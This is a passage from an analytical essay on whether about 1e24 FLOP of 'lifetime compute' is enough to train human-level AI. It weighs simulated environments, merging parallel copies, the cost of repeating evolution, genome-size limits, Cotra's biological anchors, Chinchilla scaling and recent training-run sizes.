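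A further experiment by Lin and colleagues suggests how sparse the useful moments in a child's recordings are. They shuffled the photographs' captions, a quarter at a time. With three-quarters shuffled, the better network still scored 61.2%, and it fell to chance only when they shuffled all of them. So this kind of network can learn despite a lot of irrelevant speech, provided that a fair minority of sentences describe what is in view. Some researchers select the useful moments. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025), for example, keeps a video clip and its speech only if another AI model scores them as similar enough. A child has no such filter, although a parent who points at things does some of the sorting. Lin and colleagues name pointing, gaze and the effects of the child's own actions among the signals that future systems may need to use.

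The same videos can teach a network a lot about the physical world. Aw and colleagues trained a frame-predicting network on 868 hours of unlabelled BabyView video, about three months of waking life at ten hours a day. To find an object, the researchers shift one small patch of a picture and see which other parts the network predicts will move with it. The network judged which of two points was further away with over 90% accuracy, tracked motion about as well as systems trained on labelled examples, and came close to 100% on most tests of simple physics, such as what happens when a hand pushes one object into another. Training on only 132 hours from a single child gave similar results on most tasks. So did going through that child's videos just once, in order of age, which answers the complaint about repetition, at least for these skills.

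The network didn't learn what anything is called. The physics test also left out object permanence, the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight, because the network processes only two frames at a time. The researchers supplied the procedures for getting answers out of the network, and they suggest that evolution may supply something similar in children.

### A world to grow up in

All these systems learned from recordings, whereas a child's next experience depends on what the child does. A simulated brain would need at least a simulated body, and things and people that respond to it. If the surroundings take E FLOP for each simulated second and the developer runs N lifetimes, the total becomes

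N × (R + E) × T.

The standard calculation sets E to zero and N to one.

Video games give a rough estimate of E. One graphics card capable of about 1e14 FLOP/s can draw a detailed world in real time. Running it for 1e9 seconds takes at most 1e23 FLOP, which is a tenth of the standard total and less than a thousandth of the total for five-compartment neurons. Games leave out most of what an infant gets from touch, taste and smell, and they simulate water, cloth and food poorly. A much more realistic world might take a hundred times as much computation, which would be ten times the standard total but still a small fraction of the compute for simulating a detailed brain.

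Other people are harder to supply. If a language model with 1e11 connections played the parent and spoke 100 million words, it would use only about 3e19 FLOP, at two FLOP per connection per token. Processing a thousand times as much input about what the child was doing would still add little to the compute for the whole simulation. Nobody knows if a simulated infant could learn to talk from such a parent. Hiring real people instead, at $30 an hour for 175,000 waking hours, would cost about $5 million, which is trivial next to the hardware bill. But people can't talk any faster than they do now, so a brain simulated at eighty times real time would wait eighty subjective seconds for every second a parent paused.

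Byrnes considers a version of this problem in which the system can learn only by spending tens of thousands of hours handling real objects with a robot body and chatting with people. Training would then take years however fast the computers were. He thinks this is highly unlikely, and expects videos, books and virtual reality to supply nearly all the experience the system needs, with a little practice in the real world at the end. His evidence is that people who grew up in the real world quickly learn to get around in a virtual one. But that shows skills transferring out of the richer environment, and the developer needs them to transfer from virtual worlds and recordings to the real world. In the head-camera results, watching was enough to learn about depth and motion but much less useful for learning the meanings of words, though a brain-like learner might do better with the same videos.

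### Failed lifetimes

The most efficient program needs one successful run, so N is one in the sufficiency bound. A real project would probably need more. Byrnes thinks as few as one or two full-length runs might be enough, along with many smaller studies. He believes OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full size only once, after choosing its settings from smaller experiments. He adds that developers could probably salvage a run that went wrong instead of starting again from birth.

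The comparison with GPT-3 works only if small experiments predict how large ones turn out. Developers of language models can train a series of models of increasing size and extrapolate. For a simulated brain, the small experiments would be simulations of fly or mouse brains, or of human brains for a few weeks, and none of these would show whether a learning rule keeps working through adolescence. Saving copies of the brain would help, because a developer who found a fault at a simulated age of ten might be able to restart from a copy saved at six. Even ten complete failures would raise the compute by only about one order of magnitude, but they would cost about $105 billion at the earlier price. If each run took thirty years, ten consecutive failures would take 300 years.

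### Thirty years in 140 days

How long the training takes depends on how fast the simulation can run, or on whether several copies can share the work. Byrnes estimates the speed from AlphaStar, which took 14 days and about 1e23 FLOP to train. At the same rate, 1e24 FLOP would take 140 days, so the simulation would have to run at about eighty times real time to fit in thirty subjective years.

The example assumes the standard rate and a simulation that can be divided among chips as easily as AlphaStar's training was. With five-compartment neurons, the simulation would require at least 3e26 FLOP, which would take the same hardware over a century. Adding chips would help only up to a point, because communication between them probably prevents a detailed simulation from running at eighty times real time.

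A commenter told Byrnes that the speed of a single simulation was the wrong thing to worry about. AlphaZero became strong at board games within hours, even though each game ran at a reasonable pace, because hundreds or thousands of copies played at once. In ordinary AI training, all copies start with the same connection strengths, and each calculates how its own experience should change them. The program then combines the changes and gives every copy the result. If simulated brains could learn this way, nobody would need to run one at eighty times real time.

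Byrnes imagined ten copies of a simulated 8-year-old, each spending an hour on something different, such as reading about trucks, watching a baking programme or building a virtual sandcastle. He asked whether a developer could then combine them into one child who had learned all ten things as well as if they had happened one after another. He expected a machine-learning engineer to say yes, because engineers routinely do this, and a biologist to say no, because brains didn't evolve to do it. His essay had assumed the biologist's answer as the worst case, so all thirty years would have to happen in sequence.

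The commenter replied that the biologist's answer begs the question. Animals can't split into copies and merge again, or store their experiences for exact replay, so they would never have learned in parallel even if their learning algorithm allowed it. Their failure to do so therefore doesn't show whether the algorithm allows it. There is also a general statistical reason to expect merging to help, since any single experience is a noisy guide to how a synapse should change and combining many gives a better estimate. The commenter compared it to facing a deadly maze, where anyone would rather watch other people try it first.

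That reply shows that the biologist has no good evidence against merging, but not that merging would work in a brain. Engineers usually combine copies after every small step, before the copies have become very different. After an hour, ten simulated brains would have strengthened different synapses, and after a few weeks they would have grown different ones. Adding up the changes might work if they were small and affected different parts of the brain, but it might damage memories that depend on the same synapses. Once somebody has a simulated fly that learns, an experiment on copies of it could begin to settle whether merging works.

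Byrnes agreed that parallel experience would probably be useful, but he didn't know whether it could cut thirty years to fifteen, five or two. Some learning has to happen in order. For example, a child needs to learn multiplication before exponents. If a third of a thirty-year upbringing has to happen in order and ten copies split the rest perfectly, the ordered part takes ten years and the rest takes two, so training takes twelve years at real-time speed. With a thousand copies, it would still take just over ten years.

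Dividing the work this way doesn't reduce the total FLOP, because ten copies running for one hour use as much compute as one copy running for ten hours. If the merged brain kept only half of what the copies had learned, the divided part of the upbringing would need twice the compute. The price might still fall, because copies that merged often enough to keep nearly identical synapses could share one stored set of them, and memory accounts for most of the cost of a brain-scale simulation.

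## Whether evolution's work must be added to the bill

However a developer arranges the thirty years, training starts with a newborn's brain, and the standard calculation leaves out the compute needed to produce that brain. If developers have to repeat the evolution that produced it, lifetime compute covers only the last stage of training.

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) gives the fullest version of this objection. Much of its evidence concerns animals that can do things before they have had time to learn them. A colt walks within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt from birth. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and layouts, and pups raised by mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Zador, a neuroscientist, concludes that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. He argues that selection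 would favour this because, if two species are equally good as adults, one that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth will displace one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up.

On this account, an animal's abilities come from two nested processes. Natural selection changes the genome over generations, and each animal learns during its own life. *The Genomic Code* (2024) contrasts this with AI, noting that each new artificial network starts with random connection strengths, while each new animal inherits a compressed model of what worked before. Training an artificial network therefore has to do the work of both evolution and learning, and Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as good a name for it as "supervised learning".

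Zador accepts that humans may spend more time learning than any other animal, but he thinks human learning also builds on inherited structure. Babies can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces the first time they see them, though both have to learn which face belongs to whom. He suspects something similar helps children learn language.

### What evolution's search adds up to

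Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons:

1e16 s × 1e21 animals × 1e4 FLOP/s per animal = 1e41 FLOP.

The first factor is the time since animals split from other complex life about 600 million years ago, which is nearly 2e16 seconds before Cotra rounds it down. The other two describe nematodes, tiny worms of which perhaps 1e20 to 1e22 are alive at any time. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses, so 1e4 FLOP/s allows roughly one operation per synapse per second. Seven billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s each would total 7e24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as the worms' 1e25. But the human population was tiny until recently, so Cotra assumes that the average ancestor was more like a worm.

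The total, 1e41 FLOP, is 17 orders of magnitude above the standard lifetime compute of 1e24 FLOP. At Cotra's rate, the world's animals perform 1e24 FLOP in a tenth of a second. At the earlier price for AI training, $1.4 million per 1e24 FLOP, the total would cost more than a billion times the world's annual economic output.

The estimate depends on the level of detail simulated, just as lifetime compute does. If each of a worm's 302 neurons needed five compartments, simulating one worm would take about 1e9 FLOP/s and the total would rise to 1e46 FLOP. Counting every small animal may make the estimate too high, because most of them were not human ancestors, although they were part of the environment in which those ancestors had to survive.

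Cotra's calculation leaves out the world in which the animals evolved. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) includes Nuño Sempere's objection that a rerun of evolution would have to simulate the surroundings as well as the neurons. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running the hardware for the video game Minecraft throughout evolutionary history would add 5e27 FLOP, and running a supercomputer model of the atmosphere would add 4e29. Both figures are negligible next to Cotra's total of 1e41, but they assume one machine for the whole planet. With one Minecraft machine for every 100 square metres of the Earth's surface, the surroundings would take about 2.5e40 FLOP, a quarter of Cotra's total. With one for each worm, they would take 5e48. Simulating the surroundings could therefore raise the total by many orders of magnitude, but only if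 each animal needs a detailed world of its own.

A blogger called Meandering Moose went further and counted every atom in living things and their environment, which gave 1e60 FLOP at one operation per atom per second. Ahuja and Schmidt think simulating an atom would take far more than one operation per second. It is also hard to see why the evolution of intelligence would depend on the position of each atom.

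Ege Erdil started from energy instead. The Earth's energy budget is about 4e24 joules a year, nearly all from sunlight. Landauer's principle gives the least energy that erasing one bit of information can take:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. Erdil used this to convert the energy into computation, then made large deductions for the inefficiency of real physical systems and for sunlight that played no part in evolution. He arrived at 1e36 FLOP a year, or 1e45 over a billion years.

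Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human body or brain, assuming that people turn energy into computation better than the Earth does on average. They got an upper bound of about 2e40 FLOP using the body's efficiency and 6e40 using the brain's. Their best guesses were much lower, at 2e37 and 9e37.

These figures are hard to reproduce from the method described. A billion years of sunlight at 4e24 joules a year comes to 4e33 joules. A brain that performs 1e15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5e13 FLOP from each joule, so the total should be 2e47 FLOP. The upper bounds given are over a million times lower, presumably because the model counts only a small share of the sunlight. So 2e40 FLOP, though close to Cotra's figure, only weakly supports it.

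| Basis of the estimate | Total (FLOP) | Number of 1e24-FLOP lifetimes |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, best guesses | 2e37 to 9e37 | 2e13 to 9e13 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bound from the body's efficiency | 2e40 | 2e16 |
| Cotra, nervous systems only | 1e41 | 1e17 |
| Erdil, energy budget | 1e45 | 1e21 |
| Cotra's method with five-compartment neurons | 1e46 | 1e22 |
| Meandering Moose, every atom | 1e60 | 1e36 |

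All of these describe one planet where evolution succeeded. Intelligent observers would find themselves on such a planet even if intelligent life were very rare, so a rerun of evolution might need many attempts. Erdil thought this could add as many as six orders of magnitude, but it could also add nothing. In the model he used, the unlikely steps are spread evenly through Earth's history, with the last about 300 million years ago. If the abilities that matter all appeared in the last 10 million years, none of them was one of those steps.

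Even the lowest figure in the table is more than ten trillion lifetimes, so defenders of premise 5 can't rely on better estimates of evolution's computation. They need a reason why developers won't have to repeat evolution's search.

### How much fits in a genome

One reply is that a newborn can't have inherited much. The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each letter is one of four chemicals, which takes 2 bits to record, so the genome holds 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. That is only a little more than the speech a child might hear while learning to talk, which would fill 600 megabytes as plain text. Zador compares the genome's capacity with the brain's wiring. Picking out one neuron among 1e11 takes log₂(1e11), or about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 1e14 synapses would take 3.7e15 bits. Even if every letter described wiring, the genome would be about 600,000 times too small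 to hold that list, though it can hold a set of rules for growing a brain.

This rules out inheriting anything like an adult's store of knowledge, but a short set of rules can still encode a lot of skill. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested this with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. They trained a network with 636,010 adjustable numbers to recognise handwritten digits, alongside a "genomic" network with 1,973. The small network took labels for two neurons in the large one and output the strength of the connection between them. When the small network set every connection, the large one got 94% of digits right before any training of its own, compared with about 98% for an ordinary trained network. With colour photographs, a code 92 times smaller than the network gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% after full training.

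Zador was one of the researchers, but the results don't fully support his earlier argument that inherited wiring makes learning fast. On the photographs, networks built from a compact code started at a higher level but then improved at the same rate as networks that started at random. A code fitted to handwritten digits slightly slowed learning on a new task, recognising clothes. But taking only the first two layers from the compact code helped when the group moved from photographs to house numbers, and the network learned faster than one with those layers copied directly.

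The cost depends partly on whether babies inherit a head start or a better way of learning. A developer could make up for a missing head start with extra training at the beginning. Cotra suggests that babies may be born with some grasp of faces, objects and language, which a model could need a fixed amount of extra learning to match. If babies instead inherit a better way of learning, a simulation without it would fall behind at every age.

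*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the genome's size. Learning has to supply whatever the genes can't specify, so animals with the least genetic information relative to their brains should depend most on experience. Genome length alone can't identify those animals, since mice have about as many DNA letters as people do and the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as many.

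A genome is also useless without a cell to read it. A developer who had the sequence would still have to work out how it builds a brain, or simulate the growth. If simulating nine months in the womb took as much computation per second as simulating later life, it would add less than 3% to the total. But cells in growing tissue divide, move and switch genes on and off, and simulating this may take far more computation than simulating the firing of mature neurons.

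A short description can also be hard to find. A description only 140 bits long has more than 1e42 possible versions, so trying them all at one FLOP each would take more computation than Cotra's total for evolution. Real searches don't have to try every version. Small changes to a working genome usually leave it working, and every healthy person has a slightly different one, so there are many acceptable answers. Still, we can use the genome's size to estimate how long an answer might be, but we can infer very little from it about how long the search would take.

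In a separate estimate, Cotra assumed that researchers could design a system with 7.5e8 adjustable numbers, one for each byte of the genome, and would need roughly one trial of five simulated years for each number. At 1e16 FLOP/s, her central estimate for running such a system, the total is about 1e33 FLOP. Her own median is 3e33, which is far less than evolution used but still equal to 3 billion lifetimes of computation. She doubted that researchers could design anything so compact soon. By similar reasoning, a mouse-sized system that could pick up new video games quickly would have cost only $2.25 million to train in 2020, but no such system existed.

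### How much better designers can search

Cotra gives two reasons to expect people to do better than natural selection. Food and space determined how many animals lived at once, and that number was probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival is also a noisy test, because a well-designed animal can die by accident, whereas a developer can directly test the abilities that matter. She adds that AlphaStar learned to play StarCraft with less computation than evolution used in a second, while the earliest animals with neurons were probably like tiny jellyfish. Zador concedes that artificial evolution may be much faster than natural evolution.

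Natural selection has mechanisms that make it better than random guessing. The forum post *evolution is dumb and slow right* points out that bacteria can take in DNA that already worked in other bacteria, and that large organisms have developed barriers against random changes. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi and Khajehabdollahi, 2026) notes that evolution can duplicate and reuse genetic programs that have already proved useful. These mechanisms don't remove the waste Cotra describes, and the 1e41 figure already includes any benefit from them because it is an estimate of the computation animals performed.

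The harder problem is that the improvement has to be very large. A search a trillion times more efficient than evolution would still take 1e29 FLOP, or 100,000 lifetimes. Reducing the population from 1e21 animals to a million would cut the computation by 15 orders of magnitude if everything else stayed the same, but useful mutations are rare, and a small population would probably need more generations to produce each one.

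Shuvaev and colleagues' digit experiment is a small, measured example of a much better search than evolution's. They alternated 500 times between training the large network on 10,000 images and refitting the compact inborn code, for a total of about 83 passes through the training images. Ordinary training took about 20. Finding the code therefore took roughly four times as much training of the large network as learning the task once, plus the computation for fitting the code. They could work out how to change the code directly from the trained network's connections. Natural selection can't do this, because what an animal learns doesn't rewrite its genes.

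A developer looking for a human-like learner would have neither a trained example to copy nor such quick feedback. Suppose they test K designs for t simulated seconds each. The search then takes

S = K × R × t.

At 1e15 FLOP/s, testing a thousand designs for a full lifetime each takes 1e27 FLOP, and testing a million for a week each takes 6e26. The computation of a single lifetime is enough for only about 1,600 one-week tests. AlphaStar is a poor guide here because its designers already had a learning method and could score every game as soon as it ended.

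### Writing the learning algorithm by hand

Byrnes expects developers to avoid this kind of search. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* he describes training an AI to play Pac-Man, where an inner algorithm plays the game and an outer algorithm edits the inner one. For the brain, the inner algorithm is the one the brain runs and the outer one is natural selection. Since people invented and programmed today's learning algorithms, he expects researchers to work out the brain's as well. S would then cover only the experiments that help them understand the algorithm and check their work.

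Some of Zador's evidence supports this. The visual and auditory parts of the cortex have similar wiring, which suggests that one basic circuit serves many purposes. He also knows of no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse brain doesn't. Modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, so he thinks that once someone has built a machine as capable as a mouse, human intelligence may be a small step further.

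Even that step would take a great deal of compute if developers had to repeat it by natural selection. If an average of a million people were alive at any time over 300,000 years, each performing 1e15 FLOP/s, the total would be about 1e34 FLOP, or 10 billion lifetimes of computation. Byrnes and Zador can both be right that little changed between mice and humans, but to avoid repeating that computation, developers would have to understand the change well enough to write it down.

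Byrnes's approach also becomes harder if the brain has much inborn machinery besides its learning algorithm. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes how Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which starts out somewhat like an untrained network, and a steering subsystem. Its author has suggested since 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, which are measures of success or error that guide learning. Different functions might train different parts of the cortex. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) likewise treats the genome as a source of both innate expectations and learning mechanisms.

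If there are hundreds of these cost functions, a programmer would have to find and write them all. Each might be simple, such as a reward for looking at faces, but leaving one out could prevent a simulated child from developing properly. The work might still take far less computation than evolution did. Nobody can estimate how much it would take yet, because the number of cost functions is unknown.

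### Evidence about what the brain starts with

One way to find out is to see which abilities appear without the relevant experience, as with the deer mice and the monkeys. Another example is the brain's internal map of space, whose cells respond to particular places. These cells start working when young rats first explore outside the nest, although the details of each map depend on where the animal goes. Such experiments can show that evolution supplied something, but not how much computation a programmer would need to supply the same thing. They are also less informative about adult work, because reading and programming are too recent for evolution to have supplied them directly, and people must learn them with more general abilities.

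Researchers can also test how much inborn structure a few simple rules can produce. Shuvaev and colleagues note that simple rules driven by neural activity can create orientation columns, groups of cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges at a particular angle. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who used an evolutionary search to adjust only the probabilities of connection between different types of neuron. This gave a spiking network some control of movement before it had learned anything. If simple rules could account for most of the cortex's development, AI developers would have much less to search for.

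A control test in the digit experiment also suggests that exact wiring may matter less for learning than for inborn skill. When Shuvaev and colleagues shuffled the connection strengths from the compact code, the network started at chance but still learned much faster. The right overall mix of strong and weak connections was apparently enough to help. The task was very simple, so this may not hold for a brain.

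Animal simulations could provide a stronger test. Once a simulated fly can learn, researchers could apply the same learning rule to two copies, one with real wiring and one with wiring generated from simple statistics. If both learned equally well, developers could skip most of the detail in a newborn brain. If the second copy learned a hundred times more slowly, or never learned at all, much of the fly's ability to learn would depend on its inherited wiring. Flies have so much built-in behaviour that the result might understate how far a human brain can get by learning, but the experiment would at least measure how much a better starting point helps.

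### A known starting state and an unknown one

Suppose a developer already has a complete description of a suitable newborn brain. Listing its connections takes about 3.7e15 bits, or 460 terabytes, and loading them takes trivial compute compared with simulating the brain for thirty years. How the design arose doesn't affect the compute needed to use it. Premise 5 then holds, and the upper bound is R × T, or 1e24 FLOP in the standard case. The same goes for the sufficiency bound, because billions of people have been born with working brains, so suitable starting states exist.

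Nobody yet has such a description, even for a fly or a worm. If developers must find a starting state by computation, the upper bound is R × T + S, and evolution is the only search known to have succeeded. With Cotra's figure for S, the bound is 1e41 FLOP, and the lifetime term, R × T, is negligible at 1e24 FLOP. Understanding the brain's learning algorithm could reduce S to almost nothing, while a long series of failed designs could keep it thousands or billions of times larger than R × T.

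The search for a design has to succeed only once, though. After that, anyone with the design could train another brain with R × T FLOP, so 1e24 FLOP could be a fair estimate for the second brain even if the first took far more.

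## Whether the bound applies to AI as it is trained today

AI developers train neural networks on text, pictures and practice tasks, using methods that draw little on neuroscience. They don't start from a newborn's brain or a simulation of one, so the bound of 1e24 FLOP doesn't apply directly to their methods. Cotra adjusted the bound to fit these methods in her lifetime anchor, but she gave the result little weight.

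### Cotra's factor of 1,000

Cotra multiplied lifetime compute by an uncertain factor with a median of 1,000, a value she says she chose somewhat arbitrarily. So if the human lifetime is the right comparison, she saw an even chance that 1e27 FLOP would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. The requirement could also be far higher, because her distribution for the factor has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude and a longer tail on the high side.

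Cotra's most direct evidence was the amount of experience that existing systems needed. A person reading at normal speed would take about 1e11 seconds, or 100 lifetimes, to read the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 trained on. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, trained on 200 lifetimes of play, and AlphaStar trained on 10,000. None of these systems was transformative, and she didn't expect more capable ones to need much less data.

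Cotra also thought that making a model ten times larger would raise its training compute about a hundredfold, because a larger network needs more computation at each training step and more steps. She already expected a transformative model to need ten times the brain's running compute, which suggests a factor of about 100 from this reason alone. Her other two reasons were Christiano's comparison of manufactured things with natural ones and the head start that babies may get from evolution.

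Next she lowered the probability that an amount of compute companies could already afford would be enough. She set the probability to zero for amounts below the 1e23 FLOP used to train AlphaStar, and reduced it between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, with smaller reductions for larger amounts. This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability. Epoch AI gives the anchor's final median as about 1e28 FLOP, presumably because of this cut.

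In her overall forecast, Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and three hypotheses about scaling up ordinary neural networks a combined 65%. The medians of those three run from 1e32 to 1e37 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Besides the evidence about data, she found it implausible that such a cheap opportunity could exist, because AI would have jumped from adding hundreds of billions of dollars a year to adding hundreds of trillions, with no period of moderately fast growth in between.

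Cotra described two ways the lifetime anchor could still turn out to be right, though she considered both unlikely. A transformative model might be much smaller than she expected, using only 1e11 or 1e12 FLOP per second of experience, and might learn from feedback that arrives within about ten seconds. Or researchers might quickly find a way for a very large network to learn from far less data than the trend suggested.

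### What the factor covers

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes assumes that the brain's learning algorithm is fundamentally different from today's neural networks, not just another arrangement of the same parts. He says he doesn't exactly believe this, and acknowledges that Cotra more or less explicitly rejected it for her report. But if it is true, we can learn little about the brain's algorithm from how much data GPT-3 or AlphaStar needed.

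Byrnes's charge that Cotra counts inefficiency twice concerns her use of Christiano's comparison with manufactured things. Christiano had found a larger gap in the energy needed to make something than in the energy it uses. Cotra likened lifetime compute to the first and running compute to the second, so she thought the lifetime figure needed a larger correction. Byrnes replies that if a machine learns from as many seconds of experience as a child, the gaps in running and lifetime compute have to be equal, because each lifetime total is the running rate multiplied by the same 1e9 seconds. Christiano's two ranges would then be two guesses at one number, and Byrnes rejects both because the compute estimated for the simulation already includes such inefficiency.

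Even without the manufacturing comparison, the data figures of 100 to 10,000 lifetimes give a factor of the same size for a system that runs at the brain's rate. A forecast about the methods of 2020 could therefore still use a factor of around 1,000, while one about a newly discovered brain-like algorithm could omit it.

Byrnes also guesses that it would take three to six years to put such an algorithm to use. Deep learning took about seven years to get from AlexNet, the image classifier that made it popular in 2012, to GPT-2 in 2019. In that time, people had to build the software tools and specialised chips and train a workforce, and much of this would carry over to a new kind of algorithm. He thinks it plausible, meaning a chance of more than 25%, that developers could get from understanding the algorithm to training transformative AI on an industrial scale in under ten years, and that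 the training would cost less than $10 million.

That low price assumes that the standard estimate of lifetime compute is about right and that the new algorithm runs as well on AI chips as present methods do. A brain-scale simulation would not run as well because it needs too much memory, so the price depends on Byrnes's view that the algorithm itself would need far less memory than the simulation.

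Byrnes is right that nobody could have used the algorithm before it was found, but the failure to find it is some evidence that it is hard to find. The longer companies use more than a lifetime's compute on training without finding it, the harder it appears to be to find. But that difficulty means more years of research, and multiplying FLOP by 1,000 is an odd way to represent it.

### Training compute against running compute

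Suppose a developer trained an ordinary language model as large as a brain. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, play roughly the role of synapses, so it would have about 1e14 of them. In 2022 a DeepMind study known as Chinchilla worked out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger network and more training data. People usually sum up its answer as 20 tokens per parameter. Training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, so the total is

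1e14 parameters × 20 tokens per parameter = 2e15 tokens

6 × 1e14 × 2e15 = 1.2e30 FLOP.

After training, the network uses about 2e14 FLOP to process a token, or two FLOP per parameter. Training it therefore takes 6e15 times as much computation as processing one token. A brain's lifetime computation is only 1e9 times its computation in one second, because a lifetime is 1e9 seconds long. The first ratio is 6 million times the second.

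The calculation equates a parameter with a synapse and a token with a second. It also applies DeepMind's rule to a network more than a thousand times larger than the ones in the study. Of these assumptions, equating a token with a second matters least. People read three or four words a second. If the network processes tokens at that speed, running it takes about 7e14 FLOP/s, close to the standard figure for a brain, and the gap shrinks to a factor of just under 2 million.

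The number of parameters matters much more. Under the 20-token rule, training a network with N parameters takes 120N² FLOP and processing a token takes 2N, so the ratio of training compute to running compute is 60N. A network with a ratio as low as a person's would have only 17 million parameters, about a tenth as many as a baseline model in the BabyLM competition.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gets almost the same result with a different calculation. Raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of that engineer's work. He compares this with Karnofsky's claim that the same ratio for AI might be "several hundred million", a difference he puts at about seven orders of magnitude. The two calculations agree when converted to the same units. At one token per second, a year is about 3.15e7 tokens,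 so 6e15 tokens' worth of computation is 190 million years' worth. The agreement is weak confirmation because Byrnes thinks Karnofsky was also extrapolating from language models.

A brain-sized language model would thus need about a million times the standard lifetime compute. This is consistent with the bound, which requires only that some program could do the job with less. A language model can also be useful with less compute, because it doesn't have to be as large as a brain. For 1e24 FLOP, the same rule gives about 9e10 parameters, roughly a thousandth of the number of synapses in a brain, and 1.8e12 tokens, or some 500 lifetimes of non-stop reading. A language model can therefore use the same total compute as a brain while having a much smaller network and training on much more data.

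### Why a brain gets by with so little training

The researcher Carl Shulman, whose argument Byrnes reports, attributes the gap to the length of human life. By the Chinchilla rule, a learner the size of a brain should train for millions of years. Early humans had only a few decades to learn, even if longer training would have made better use of their brains. A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) argued similarly that an animal can double its data only by doubling its lifespan or the rate at which its neurons take in information, and that both are close to fixed. If brains are so large partly to make up for short lives, a machine without that limit might match human abilities using a much smaller network and much more data.

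Another commenter replied that a small network trained for a long time might have the same abilities today as a large one trained briefly, but the large one would learn new things faster. For many purposes, such as starting an unfamiliar job, employers most want the ability to learn quickly.

Byrnes thinks Shulman's explanation is partly right but doubts it accounts for most of the gap. People's skills often level off, which would be surprising if everyone died having had only a tiny fraction of the training their brains could use. He also sees no reason why a rule measured on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, should hold even roughly for the cortex. And he doubts the brain's memory is nearly as large as the explanation requires.

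Byrnes originally estimated that an adult's 1e14 synapses store at most about 1e11 bits of learned information. He raised this limit to about 1e12 bits after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books. If a network with 1e11 parameters could hold what an adult knows, the training ratio would fall to 6e12 and the gap would fall to a factor of 6,000, removing three of the seven orders of magnitude.

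The spare capacity may still be necessary for learning. Byrnes came to think that a brain keeps track of a huge number of unlikely hypotheses about the world, in case evidence for one of them builds up. Most of that record is useless once learning is over. Similarly, developers often get better results by training a large network and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start. So 1e11 parameters might be enough to store an adult's knowledge but too few to acquire it in thirty years.

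Differences in experience could also explain part of the gap. A commenter on Cotra's update estimated that a person takes in a few billion tokens of language, at most a hundredth of what large language models train on, and called most internet text garbage. Children get material roughly in order of difficulty, and people can choose what to look at next, but the Chinchilla experiments didn't test the effect of either. The same commenter estimated that people also take in about 1e15 bits through their senses, which teaches them how the physical world behaves before they learn much from words.

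That figure led someone else to question whether people learn efficiently. A token carries at most about 20 bits, so GPT-3's training text came to no more than 6e12 bits, less than a hundredth of the childhood total. The reply was that raw sensory input is very repetitive. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing as an infant, also became highly educated with much less of it. The comparison therefore depends on how much of the sensory input is useful, and nobody knows how to measure that.

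A third commenter suggested that evolution had already done the brain's main training. If so, some of the missing computation comes from the search for a starting state.

If short lives explain most of the gap, developers may be able to reach human competence by training small networks on plenty of data with known methods, and the brain's size is a poor guide to the compute required. If the brain instead has a better learning algorithm, networks will keep needing far more experience than people do until someone discovers it. The BabyLM results fit the second explanation a little better, because networks trained on about as many words as a child encounters still fall short on grammar. But those networks also used only about a millionth of the compute a brain uses in a lifetime.

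### Training runs that have passed 1e24

When Cotra wrote her report, no training run had used as much computation as the standard lifetime, but the first known runs to do so came soon afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that Google's language model PaLM, from 2022, used about 2.5e24 FLOP. Outside estimates are about 2e25 for GPT-4 and about 5e26 for xAI's Grok 4.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Number of 1e24-FLOP lifetimes |
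|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 2019 | 1e23 | 0.1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3e23 | 0.3 |
| PaLM | 2022 | 2.5e24 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2e25 | 20 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5e26 | 500 |

The largest training runs have probably grown since Grok 4. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, cites Epoch AI data showing that the compute available for training grows 3.6-fold a year. One year of growth at that rate would bring the largest runs to about 2e27 FLOP, but this is an extrapolation, not an estimate for any particular model.

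Neither PaLM nor GPT-4 could do an adult's job. This is strong evidence against reading 1e24 FLOP as a ceiling on the compute needed with known methods. It isn't quite proof, because a method that was already known might have worked if someone had tried it at that scale. But several companies had the money and a strong motive to look for such a method, and they didn't find one even after using hundreds of times 1e24 FLOP.

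Other estimates of lifetime compute are higher. If each neuron needs five compartments, a lifetime takes 3e26 to 1e27 FLOP, a range that training runs reached only recently. A clock-driven simulation would take 1.4e28 FLOP, which no training run has reached. Someone who thinks the brain's computation depends on this much detail can therefore say that no AI has yet been trained with much more than a lifetime's worth of compute.

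The sufficiency bound is consistent with any of these values, because one program's failure can't show that every other program would fail on the same budget.

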